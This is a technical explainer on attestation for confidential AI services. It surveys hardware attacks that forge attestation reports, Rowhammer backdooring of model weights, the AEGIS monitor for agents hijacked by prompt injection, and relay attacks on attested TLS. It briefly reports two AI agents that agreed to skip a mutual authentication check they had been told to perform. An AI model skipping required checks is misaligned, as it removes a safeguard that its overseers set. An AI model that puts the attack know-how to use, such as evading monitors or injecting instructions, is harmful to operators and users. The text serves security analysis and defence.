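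*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrates this attack on neural network weights in an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The paper cites earlier work in which a single flip in the highest exponent bit cut a model's accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of all weights were vulnerable. *GPUHammer* newly shows that Rowhammer can produce damaging flips in a GPU's own memory. The A6000 is a workstation card, and the demonstration does not establish that the attack works on the H100s in Private Processing.

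An operator would probably notice if a model lost nearly all its accuracy, even though attestation would not detect the change. *ROBBIN* (2026) explores a subtler use of Rowhammer to insert a backdoor into a running model. The vulnerable bits differ from one memory chip to the next, so an attacker can't prepare one set of flips for every server. According to *ROBBIN*, hammering for 200 to 500 refresh cycles makes a given chip's flips reproducible. The attack therefore requires work on each target, which makes widespread use harder but might not deter someone targeting one particular server.

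Operators have some defences. Error-correcting memory repairs isolated flips, and giving each customer a separate GPU keeps an attacker's program away from the memory that holds the weights. An operator could also read the weights back from the GPU and hash them again. Reading 80 gigabytes of weights over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes per second would take 1.6 seconds. A flipped weight normally stays flipped until the server reloads the model, so a check every few minutes has a good chance of finding it. Users would still receive answers from the altered model until then, and the operator has to be able to trust the program that does the checking.

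Meta acknowledges that the H100's memory is not encrypted and that an attacker with physical access might also insert equipment between the memory and the processor. It relies on the chip's packaging and the memory's high speed to make this difficult.

### Measuring an agent's tools

Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest that attestation could cover what an agent can do, as well as what software it runs, by fixing the agent's tools when a session starts and including them in the initial measurement. A relying party could then confirm from one hardware-signed report that the agent had only the tools an authority had approved, and that nobody had altered them since. They call the idea speculative and acknowledge that it would not show whether the tools suit the task or whether their code has flaws.

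Tools that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends web requests are both ordinary, but an agent with both can steal documents. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this the composition problem and propose separately assessing each session's combination of tools. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible subsets, so nobody could review them all by hand.

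If the approved list includes a general-purpose tool, such as a command line or a code interpreter, the agent can write and run new programs during the session. The measurement would still be correct, but knowing that the agent had no other tools would reveal very little about what it could do.

Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe an experiment in which two agents had instructions to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed to skip the check in one direction. The researchers who ran the experiment thought the models had treated the rule as negotiable. Hashing the prompt would have confirmed that it contained the rule, but not that the agents followed it. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary software outside the model has to enforce such rules.

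### Attesting behaviour with AEGIS

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, a system that records what an agent does and compares it with a list of permitted actions. They designed it for shared scientific computing clusters, where an agent runs with all of a researcher's access rights. Their main concern is an agent hijacked by prompt injection. Ordinary access controls don't stop such an agent because its login is genuine and its permissions are valid.

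Suppose an agent analyses genetic data for one project. Its profile might let it read that project's files, contact one language-model provider and send up to 10 megabytes. AEGIS then works as follows:

1. Small programs in the server's kernel record the agent's system calls, which are its requests to open files, start programs and use the network.
2. Once a second, a collector on the same server signs a bundle of these records.
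3. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile and with the actions of other agents.
4. If the agent has broken a rule, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to files, suspend it or stop it.

Hidden instructions would cause a violation if they sent the agent to another project's files or to an unknown server. Comparing agents helps when one agent leaves stolen data in a shared folder for another to send out.

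Li and colleagues tested four attacks three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them. The median delay was half a second, as expected for attacks that began halfway through a one-second interval. With ten-second intervals, it was five seconds. The central verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the default interval, but in a worst-case test of the kernel programs, constant file reading became 28% slower.

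AEGIS seems to have detected the attacks too late to prevent the thefts. Before it reacted, the four attacks had sent a median of 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes. In separate controlled tests, the complete attacks sent 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes, so at least three of the four had apparently sent everything before AEGIS reacted. These amounts are small, but a typical secret key is only 32 bytes long. AEGIS is more useful against an attacker who needs minutes to copy a large dataset.

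The tests also provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. In the controlled tests, AEGIS caught one of the four attacks only with an optional list of known injection patterns, which is off by default. Removing any one of four specialised checks let the matching attack through. In tests of normal work, AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 actions. Even if those actions were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, or 70 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

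AEGIS checks actions only against the profile, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an action the profile doesn't cover is not a violation. AEGIS can generate profiles by having a language model read the task description, but Li and colleagues recommend human review where security matters. AEGIS also can't read encrypted traffic. If the hijacked agent put a patient's record in a prompt to the permitted provider and stayed within its data limit, AEGIS could not distinguish the prompt from an ordinary request.

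Its observer is much harder for a misled agent to tamper with than a check in the agent's own process. But it runs in the kernel of the server it observes, and Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the cluster's scheduler are all trustworthy. They exclude attackers who start with administrator rights. An attacker who had compromised the kernel could hide the forbidden actions and give the collector a list of permitted ones to sign. An operator who feared this would have to check the kernel from outside it.

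## Can trusted hardware be made to sign a false report?

Yes, researchers have produced false reports that pass verification for server processors from both AMD and Intel, in one case with about $10 of equipment. A report on a confidential virtual machine is true only if the hardware does three things, and published attacks have made it fail at each. The hardware must keep its signing key secret. It must measure the virtual machine correctly and preserve the result until it signs the report. It must also enforce the isolation described in the report, because a correct launch measurement means little if the host can then rewrite the machine's memory.

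### Fabricked: a false measurement under a genuine signature

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used only software to make an AMD processor sign a report describing a clean virtual machine while the processor was running a modified one. The signing key never left the chip.

SEV-SNP depends on a table in main memory, the reverse map table, that records which software may use each 4-kilobyte page. When the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to a confidential virtual machine, the hardware checks the table and blocks the write. The table also has entries for its own pages, so the hypervisor can't edit it. The AMD Secure Processor fills in the first entries when the host turns SEV-SNP on.

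The AMD Secure Processor's writes reach memory through the Data Fabric, a network inside the main processor that carries data between cores, memory and devices. The motherboard's boot firmware sets some of the network's routing rules and should then have them locked. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted because it comes from the motherboard maker or the cloud provider. In the attack, malicious firmware skips the lock. While the AMD Secure Processor sets up the table, the host diverts that processor's writes to an address where nothing receives them. The AMD Secure Processor gets no error and reports success. The table still has the contents the host put there, which let the host edit it.

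Two faults made this possible. The AMD Secure Processor's firmware never checked that the rules were locked. The Data Fabric also applied rules meant for devices to the AMD Secure Processor's memory writes, although it ignores those rules for writes from the main cores. Schlüter and colleagues could not establish whether this second behaviour is a hardware bug. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the problem to older designs in which everyone trusted the boot firmware and hypervisor. Confidential computing treated both as untrusted but still let them configure the network.

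The AMD Secure Processor computes a modified machine's launch measurement correctly, then stores it in memory that the table should protect. Once the host can edit the table, it can replace the stored value with one from a clean machine, and the next report contains the clean value. Schlüter and colleagues report a 100% success rate. In a service such as WhatsApp's Private Processing, if the launch measurement were forged, the phone could not rely on any of the later checks on files and models.

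A second demonstration left the report accurate. SEV-SNP has a debug mode in which the host can ask the AMD Secure Processor to decrypt a virtual machine's memory, and the report shows whether that mode is on. Schlüter and colleagues turned it on after attestation finished. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and over 1,006 runs the attack needed 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average. The virtual machine could not detect the failed attempts.

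Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack on one processor, a 16-core EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and did not try rented cloud servers, where providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the machine. Intel's TDX, a technology for confidential virtual machines, also treats boot firmware as untrusted, but the researchers could not study its checks because Intel does not document them.

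AMD learned of the attack in August 2025. Its security notice from April 2026, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, attributes the flaw to the missing lock check and lists firmware fixes, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025, for four series of EPYC server processors. The notice says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", but the fixes also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors, so owners of older servers should install them too. AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10. This type of score is lower for attacks that require administrator rights, but lowering it makes little sense here because SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from the host's administrator.

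### Other ways through the isolation

An earlier attack had already reached the same table. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, describes an October 2025 notice about a flaw that let an administrator write to the table during setup on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. Fixing that flaw evidently did not establish that the rest of the setup was sound.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that also redirects the AMD Secure Processor's writes, but to places useful to the attacker. The hypervisor can make the processor write values that the attacker chose by changing the addresses of devices inside the chip. This is a confused-deputy attack, like the misuse of a hardware keystore, except that the misused authority belongs to the root of trust.

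*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) describes an attack on a running virtual machine and concludes that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading is switched on. This feature lets one processor core run two threads at once. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), the threads share a component that tracks a program's position in its working memory, and poor coordination between the threads lets an attacker divert the program or corrupt its data. The launch measurement would remain accurate during the attack.

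The host can also learn secrets without changing anything. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that recover a neural network's weights or its users' inputs by watching how encrypted memory changes. These may be the only secrets worth stealing from an AI service, and an attacker who can get them this way does not need a false report.

### Attacks on memory modules

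A person with access to the server's memory modules can get around the protection table without tampering with the Data Fabric. Each module has a small chip that stores its size. In BadRAM, published in December 2024, researchers changed the data on this chip so that the module reported twice its real capacity.

Suppose a module has eight cells but reports 16. The processor uses addresses 0 to 15, and addresses 3 and 11 are aliases, meaning they both lead to the same cell. If a confidential virtual machine owns address 3, the table blocks the host from using it. But the table lists address 11 as ordinary memory, so the host can use it to read or overwrite the protected cell. The cell's contents remain encrypted, but an attacker can corrupt them or put back an older encrypted value. Schlüter and colleagues report that BadRAM was also used to forge attestation.

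The equipment costs $10, according to SecurityWeek. The attack does not always require physical access. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an administrator could carry out the whole attack in software if the manufacturer had left the chip that reports the memory's size unlocked, as some do to support coloured lights on gaming memory. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory configuration during boot, CyberInsider reports.

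Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, gets past that check. The attacker puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the module and the motherboard. The interposer behaves normally during boot and creates aliases later. It costs less than $50, according to The Hacker News (2025), and gives the attacker access to memory protected by SEV-SNP or by SGX, Intel's older technology for isolating part of a program.

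### Stealing a key by listening

WireTap and TEE.fail, also from 2025, use interposers that only record traffic. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and the encrypted forms are 7f and c2. Someone who records the sequence c2, 7f, c2 can't decrypt anything, but can see that the first and third answers match. If they know that the first was "no", they can work out the other two.

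A program that signs a report uses successive pieces of a secret number to choose which values to look up in a small table. An attacker who matches the encrypted values to the table's entries can reconstruct the secret number and calculate the signing key.

WireTap used this method against SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. The researchers obtained an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory. Its setup cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work, and needed only second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

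Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation keys, even though the server had every security update installed. They used it to certify an attestation key of their own, which could then sign SGX or TDX reports about software that had no hardware protection. Unlike Fabricked, this attack doesn't need the processor to sign anything, so the attacker can write the report on a different computer.

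Chuang and colleagues also attacked an AMD Zen 5 server, extracting signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still record the encrypted data on its way to the memory module. The keys belonged to the customer's software, not to AMD's attestation system, so the attack broke the virtual machine's isolation but did not provide a way to forge AMD's reports.

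| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | The module's size chip, or administrator rights if the chip is unlocked | Forged SEV-SNP reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | An interposer in the server | Access to memory protected by SGX or SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | An interposer in the server | An SGX attestation key |
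| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An interposer in the server | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX reports, and customers' keys on AMD |

### What happens to GPU attestation

NVIDIA's GPUs sign their own reports. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to steal a GPU's key. With this and a forged TDX report, they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without any protection.

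The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running software inside TDX. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was an interface to a language model. A user of the language model could have received valid evidence for both the processor and the GPU while the operator read every prompt.

An accurate GPU report can still fail to protect the user, because it shows only that some GPU is in an approved state. Software in the confidential virtual machine has to establish that this GPU is the one doing the work, and the user relies on the processor's report as evidence that nobody has tampered with that software. If the processor's report is false, the operator can replace the software and supply any GPU report it likes.

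### What the manufacturers exclude

AMD and Intel do not claim to stop these physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In its earlier response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data.

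Some newer Intel processors have an optional mode that checks the integrity of encrypted memory. Intel recommends it against aliases like those in Battering RAM, but does not claim that it prevents passive recording. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption method on existing processors with an update. The method is weaker because it was designed to protect more memory. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version can protect up to a terabyte. A large language model needs far more than 512 megabytes, so confidential AI services depend on the weaker design.

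Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts the operator's data centre and fears only outsiders or malicious software. But suppliers often promise more than that. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the purpose of trusted execution environments as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. The company that runs the chip has physical access to it, so a customer who wants protection from that company has to trust it not to open the server, or trust somebody else to watch it.

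Chuang and colleagues make this criticism of blockchain networks, some of which let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. A large cloud provider has guards, cameras and many employees who might notice an interposer, so the gap matters less there. It still matters for a service like Private Processing, which has to keep out its own operator. The GPU has the same kind of gap because, as Meta acknowledges, the H100's memory is unencrypted.

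### Patches and version-bound keys

When a manufacturer can fix a flaw in firmware, verifiers can regain confidence in the machine as follows:

1. The manufacturer releases corrected firmware with a higher security version number.
2. The operator installs it, normally by updating the motherboard's firmware and restarting.
3. The processor derives a new signing key for the new version.
4. The verifier raises its minimum version and rejects reports below it.

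If the verifier still accepts the old firmware version, a malicious operator can leave the flawed firmware in place and continue to pass attestation. For Fabricked, AMD's notice gives the minimum version for each processor series, such as version 5 for the series that Schlüter and colleagues tested.

The third step prevents old firmware from posing as new. Before SEV-SNP, AMD's processors used one signing key for every firmware version. An attacker could install an old version with a known hole, copy the key, and sign reports that claimed the latest version. SEV-SNP instead derives each version's key from a chain of hashes. Shen and Qin describe how this works on AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. For a single firmware component, the chain is:

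```
s255 = secret starting value
s254 = hash(s255)
...
s29  = hash(s30)
s28  = hash(s29)
```

Firmware with version 28 receives the value s28, from which the processor derives its signing key. Suppose version 28 has a vulnerability that version 29 fixes. An attacker who takes over version 28 can copy s28 and hash it to compute s27, s26 and so on, but would have to reverse the hash to find s29. The attacker can therefore sign reports for version 28 and below, but not for later versions. In practice, the key depends on the versions of several components, each with its own hash chain.

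This calculation uses nothing from the firmware except its version numbers. Shen and Qin consider adding a hash of the firmware, so that altered firmware with the right version number would get the wrong key. But this would prevent AMD from releasing two builds under one version number. It would also stop newer firmware from producing keys for older versions, a capability AMD deliberately supports.

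### When the secret at the start of the chain leaks

A version-bound key is useful only while the starting value stays secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed how to extract that value from a Milan processor without physical access. An attacker with the value can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet.

The attack has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the AMD Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw in the permanent code that starts it. AMD had briefly disclosed this flaw in 2021. The second, BadFuse, targets the fuses in the chip that store the secret. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to use this to recover the secret. The attacker needs full control of the host and its firmware storage, which a cloud provider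 has. Shen and Qin tested the attack on an EPYC 7413 and claim it only for Milan.

AMD published a security notice about MilanLaunchy but told Shen and Qin that BadFuse required no action, because an attacker has to use MilanLaunchy first, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This reasoning is unconvincing because AMD cannot change the permanent code in processors it has sold, so an attacker can always reinstall the old, vulnerable firmware. The 2021 remedy let customers see from the version-bound key that a machine was running old firmware. BadFuse defeats that remedy by letting the attacker sign as the newest version.

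A manufacturer or verifier can revoke a stolen key, which means telling verifiers to reject its certificate. Each key belongs to one processor, so revoking it does not affect other machines. But someone must first know which key leaked. Keysight (2025) points out that a verifier cannot tell from a report whether a thief signed it. A careful thief would not publish the key or use it in a way that drew attention.

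A cautious verifier could reject the entire Milan generation, but this would also exclude every honest server that uses it. Even a new key would not help for long against TEE.fail, because the attacker could extract it from the same machine in the same way. A verifier could instead accept only particular processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing those known to be in physically secure places, and several blockchain projects have begun to do so. Intel similarly suggests that operators identify which processors' certificates belong to them. This excludes keys stolen from unlisted processors, but an employee could still steal a key from a listed one, or someone could steal it before the processor reached the data centre.

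### Reports signed before the patch

Suppose a company launches an AI server on 1 October 2025. The verifier checks the server's report and releases the key that decrypts the model. On 1 December, the operator installs the fix for Fabricked and restarts the server. A new report shows the required version.

The new report is good evidence that the server is now safe from Fabricked. The October report has become doubtful, even though its signature is still valid, because a malicious host could have forged the measurement or turned on debug mode afterwards. Nothing in the report would distinguish these cases from an honest launch, and the fix does not change anything that happened in the two months before it.

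The company should therefore replace every password and key the server held during that time. It can encrypt the model again with a new key, but if somebody has already copied the weights, the new key protects only the company's own copy. Logs that depended on the October report are also less trustworthy, so an auditor relying on them would need other evidence, such as records kept by the services the AI system contacted.

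A stolen key also makes archived reports harder to trust, because a thief can sign a new report and claim that it is old. An auditor who stored a report when it arrived can show that it existed on that date. This rules out forgery by anyone who learned of the attack later, but not by someone who already knew of it. Researchers told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and the first fix came 115 days later.

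### Who could carry out these attacks

Fabricked requires control of both the hypervisor and the boot firmware. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. This would stop many intruders, but not a cloud provider that has its own motherboards made. To use an interposer, someone has to open the server, fit extra hardware and collect the recordings without being caught. An attacker who breaks into a cloud customer's website over the internet normally has none of this access.

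Attestation also makes it much harder for a dishonest administrator to read customers' prompts. An administrator can read them from an ordinary server's memory in a few minutes with standard tools, but needs an unpublished flaw or time alone with the hardware if the server is patched and uses SEV-SNP or TDX. For most companies, that is a worthwhile improvement over relying on the operator's promise.

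The protection is weaker against an attacker who wants to impersonate many servers. With a key from a single Intel processor, the attacker can sign reports for any number of unprotected machines, unless the verifier limits which processors it accepts or detects the same processor's identity appearing too often. The attacker could therefore run an entire fake service after breaking into just one server, perhaps an old one bought second-hand.

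## Does valid evidence come from the machine that receives the data?

Valid evidence does not necessarily come from the machine that receives the data. An attestation report can be accurate in every field and describe machine A while the user's data goes to machine B. The user then knows that a sound machine exists, but an attacker could still be reading the data on machine B.

In 2008, the computer scientist Bryan Parno described this problem for people checking their own computers, and called it the cuckoo attack. Suppose malware controls a laptop, and its owner uses a phone to check the laptop before typing a password:

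1. The phone sends the laptop a nonce, 5831.
2. The malware forwards 5831 to a clean computer that the attacker owns, perhaps in another country.
3. The clean computer's TPM signs its register values together with 5831.
4. The malware passes this quote back to the phone.
5. The phone finds a valid signature, the right nonce and the register values of approved software.
6. The owner types the password into the laptop, and the malware records it.

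The quote does not show which computer is on the owner's desk. The manufacturer's certificate shows only that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, and the attacker's TPM is also genuine.

A fresh nonce stops a compromised machine from replaying old evidence, but the machine can still relay the challenge to a clean computer, whose TPM then signs a response containing that nonce. The nonce therefore shows that the signature is recent, but not which TPM produced it.

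### An unchecked nonce in Veraison

A nonce stops replay only if the verifier compares the nonce in the evidence with the one it sent. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) found this comparison missing in Veraison, an open-source verifier built on the IETF's architecture. Veraison's main program issues the nonce but leaves the checking to separate modules, called schemes, one for each type of evidence.

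The TPM scheme that Sokolov tested checked the quote's signature and the digest of its registers, but it did not compare the nonce inside the quote with the nonce for the current session. An attacker who captured one good quote could submit it again later, and Veraison would return its favourable verdict, "affirming", whatever had happened to the machine since. The replay worked until the operator changed the key or the reference values. The verdict included the current session's nonce, which the main program had copied in, so it looked as though Veraison had compared the nonces.

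Sokolov read the source code of Veraison's other TPM scheme and found the same omission. The three schemes he examined for other platforms, including SEV-SNP, do compare the nonces. His fix changes one line so that the TPM scheme passes on the quote's nonce, and adds a rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With this fix, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a new one. He used an emulated TPM, but that matters little because the fault is in the verifier's code.

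He reported the fault on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that passes the nonce on and tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the comparison rule, so operators still have to add one.

### Binding evidence to the encrypted connection

To stop relay, the evidence has to identify the connection that will carry the data. Most services encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. In simplified form, the current version begins with this handshake:

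1. The client sends a random value and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server returns its own half, and both sides compute the same shared secret.
3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret and the handshake messages, then start sending data.

Suppose a user wants to reach an attested AI server, A, but an attacker has redirected the connection to another machine, B. If the evidence contains only a nonce, B forwards the nonce to A and returns A's report. The user's software accepts the report and encrypts the prompt with keys it shares with B.

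A common defence is for A to create a key pair inside its confidential virtual machine and put a hash of the public key in the report. The exchange then goes differently:

1. The user's software connects to B and sends a nonce.
2. B opens its own connection to A and forwards the nonce.
3. A returns a report containing the nonce and the hash of A's public key.
4. B forwards the report to the user's software.
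5. The user's software now requires a signature from A's private key over the handshake messages it exchanged with B.
6. B can't produce that signature, so the user's software closes the connection.

If B instead forwarded every message unchanged, the user's software and A would share the secret, and B would carry encrypted data it couldn't read.

This defence fails if B has a copy of A's private key, because B can then produce the signature in step 5. To guard against that, A can put a value derived from the connection itself in the report. A toy key exchange shows why this helps. Each side picks a secret number, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after division by 23:

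```
user's secret 6:       5^6  leaves 8
attacker's secret 3:   5^3  leaves 10
server's secret 15:    5^15 leaves 19

user and attacker:     10^6 and 8^3   both leave 6
attacker and server:   19^3 and 10^15 both leave 5
```

The user's software shares the secret 6 with B, while A shares the secret 5 with B. If A's report contains a hash of 5, the user's software will detect that it doesn't match the hash of 6, even if B has stolen A's signing key. Real key exchanges use very large numbers, so an attacker has no practical way to make the two secrets match.

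A server can produce its evidence before, during or after the handshake. Producing it during the handshake saves a round trip. But TLS derives the keys for application data from the handshake messages, including the one that carries the evidence, so that evidence can't include a value derived from those keys. The server can include such a value if it produces the evidence after the handshake.

### Diversion to a machine with a stolen key

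*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols for attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS. Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed IETF protocol called TLS-a both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, which ties a server's public key to a name such as example.com. Without that certificate, the evidence shows what software a server runs but not whose server it is. According to slides presented at FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, the measurement also doesn't cover the server's hostname.

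This allows a diversion attack, in which the user's connection ends at the wrong machine and that machine supplies its own evidence. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft, specifies what the attacker needs:

- control of the network, so that the attacker can read, block, alter and redirect messages, but can't break the cryptography;
- access to the attestation key of any one machine in the world.

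An attacker with that machine's key can sign a report containing the expected launch measurement and the attacker's own public key. Both are present on the connection, so binding the evidence to that connection doesn't help. The draft cites TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM as practical examples.

Press coverage has sometimes left out the second requirement. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes silent redirection to a compromised machine without saying that the attacker needs an attestation key. Without that key, someone who controls a café's wireless network couldn't carry out the attack.

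Requiring an ordinary certificate alongside the evidence makes diversion harder for an outsider, who would also need the certificate's private key. It protects less against the service's own operator, who controls the domain name and can normally obtain a certificate for any machine.

### Seven ways to bind the evidence

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) later studied relay attacks on protocols that send evidence during the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* describes seven schemes that they modelled in ProVerif. This program represents a protocol as an exchange of symbols, treats the cryptography as unbreakable, and searches for any sequence of messages that defeats a stated goal.

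The goals were to tie the evidence to the shared secret, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and to the keys that encrypt application data. An earlier version of the draft by Sardar and colleagues gives the results:

| What ties the evidence to the connection | Where the researchers found it | Shared secret | Handshake keys | Data keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's random value from TLS | Meta's earlier design | No | No | No |
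| A nonce sent for attestation | No product named | No | No | No |
| An "early exporter", a value TLS can derive early in the handshake | No product named | Yes | No | No |
| The server's public key | No product named | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Meta's updated design, Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a consortium's demonstration code | No | No | No |
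| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An IETF draft, since withdrawn | Yes | No | No |

The group's own proposal also ties the evidence to the handshake keys but not to the data keys. The researchers suspect that no scheme confined to the handshake can tie evidence to the data keys without extra assumptions. They count every scheme that fails to do so as vulnerable to relay. This standard is strict but reasonable, because the data keys protect the prompt.

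They started from a version of the protocol where they had already fixed the diversion attack, so the relay attacks are a separate problem. The model covers only connections where the server proves its identity and the two sides share no key beforehand.

### What a relay attacker must already have

The attacker has to receive the user's connection and be able to reach the genuine server. If the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker can then forward the user's nonce to that server and return its report to the user. If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. This private key is different from the attestation key used in diversion. Software inside the confidential virtual machine normally creates it, and the processor's manufacturer is not involved.

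Slides by Sardar (2026) describe two ways the private key can get out: through a bug in the server's code, or through an operator who supplies the key to the machine from outside. The draft adds a third, weak random numbers, which could let an attacker guess the key. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, a faulty random-number instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The researchers don't claim that this fault exposed any particular attested service. But a report can't rule that out, because the processor signs the hash of the public key without checking how the software generated the key.

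An attacker who can take a private key from the server can sometimes read the prompts there too. But a bug might leak only a few bytes of memory once, and if those bytes contain the key, the attacker can use it for as long as the server does. The danger is greater for a server that keeps one key for weeks. Private Processing creates a new key pair for each connection, so an attacker would have to obtain each key almost immediately, or predict it.

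CVE-2026-33697 is the public record of the relay flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI work in confidential virtual machines, and its description mentions the stolen key. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10, based on an attack that needs local access and is highly complex.

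Sardar and colleagues compare this score with AMD's 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unreliable because AMD's low score is hard to defend and different bodies scored the Cocos AI flaw at 7.5 and 7.8. The researchers' list of critical advisories also includes one about Contrast failing to detect some substituted software images, which is not a relay attack.

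Two further advisories for Cocos AI, both scored 9.1, concern mistakes in its code. In one, the verifier could accept an AMD report whose field for the caller's data was empty or missing. That field is supposed to tie the report to the connection, so accepting such a report removes the protection of any scheme in the table.

### Replies from vendors and the IETF

The researchers first told a vendor about the relay flaw on 7 October 2025 and received an acknowledgement on 14 December. Cocos AI's later post, *TLS and TEEs*, lists the company's own product among those the researchers showed to be vulnerable. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), no patch or complete workaround existed when the public record appeared on 26 March 2026. By April, CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) listed only versions before 0.9.0 as affected.

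Other developers responded over the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its demonstration code on 22 July. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July. Privasys, another supplier, moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still consider Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable, and their timeline lists no acknowledgement from Meta. They warn that commercial security reviews often omit formal analysis and can miss such flaws. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days reviewing WhatsApp's service, with attested TLS in scope.

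Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, accepts the finding but objects to headlines that call the trust mechanism broken. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help a customer whose prompts reach the wrong machine.

The IETF now has a working group, SEAT, for combining attestation with secure connections. Sardar describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The draft in the last row of the table was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. A successor sends evidence both during and after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that sending evidence during the handshake still permits relay, and that sending it afterwards would be enough alone. This is still disputed, and Sardar's draft had no official IETF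 standing in August. In an earlier conference abstract, Sardar had recommended attestation during the handshake because it was faster.

### Comparing the remedies

Relay and diversion need different remedies because the evidence comes from the right machine only in a relay.

| Remedy | Does it stop relay? | Does it stop diversion? | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the evidence to the finished connection | Yes, if it covers the data keys | No | The attestation key is secret, and the measured software reports the connection correctly |
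| Accept only registered machines | No | Yes, unless the stolen key comes from a registered machine | Somebody registered the right machines |
| Check distance or location | Only over long distances | Only over long distances | Precise timing, or direct access to the machine |
| Publish accepted identities in a log | No | It can expose a machine that shouldn't be there | Somebody watches the log, and its keeper is honest |

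Sardar and colleagues believe that attestation after the handshake can tie evidence to the data keys. This approach adds a round trip before the user can safely send data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties evidence to the current connection and checks the service's identity separately. TLSLatch requires no changes to existing applications or TLS libraries.

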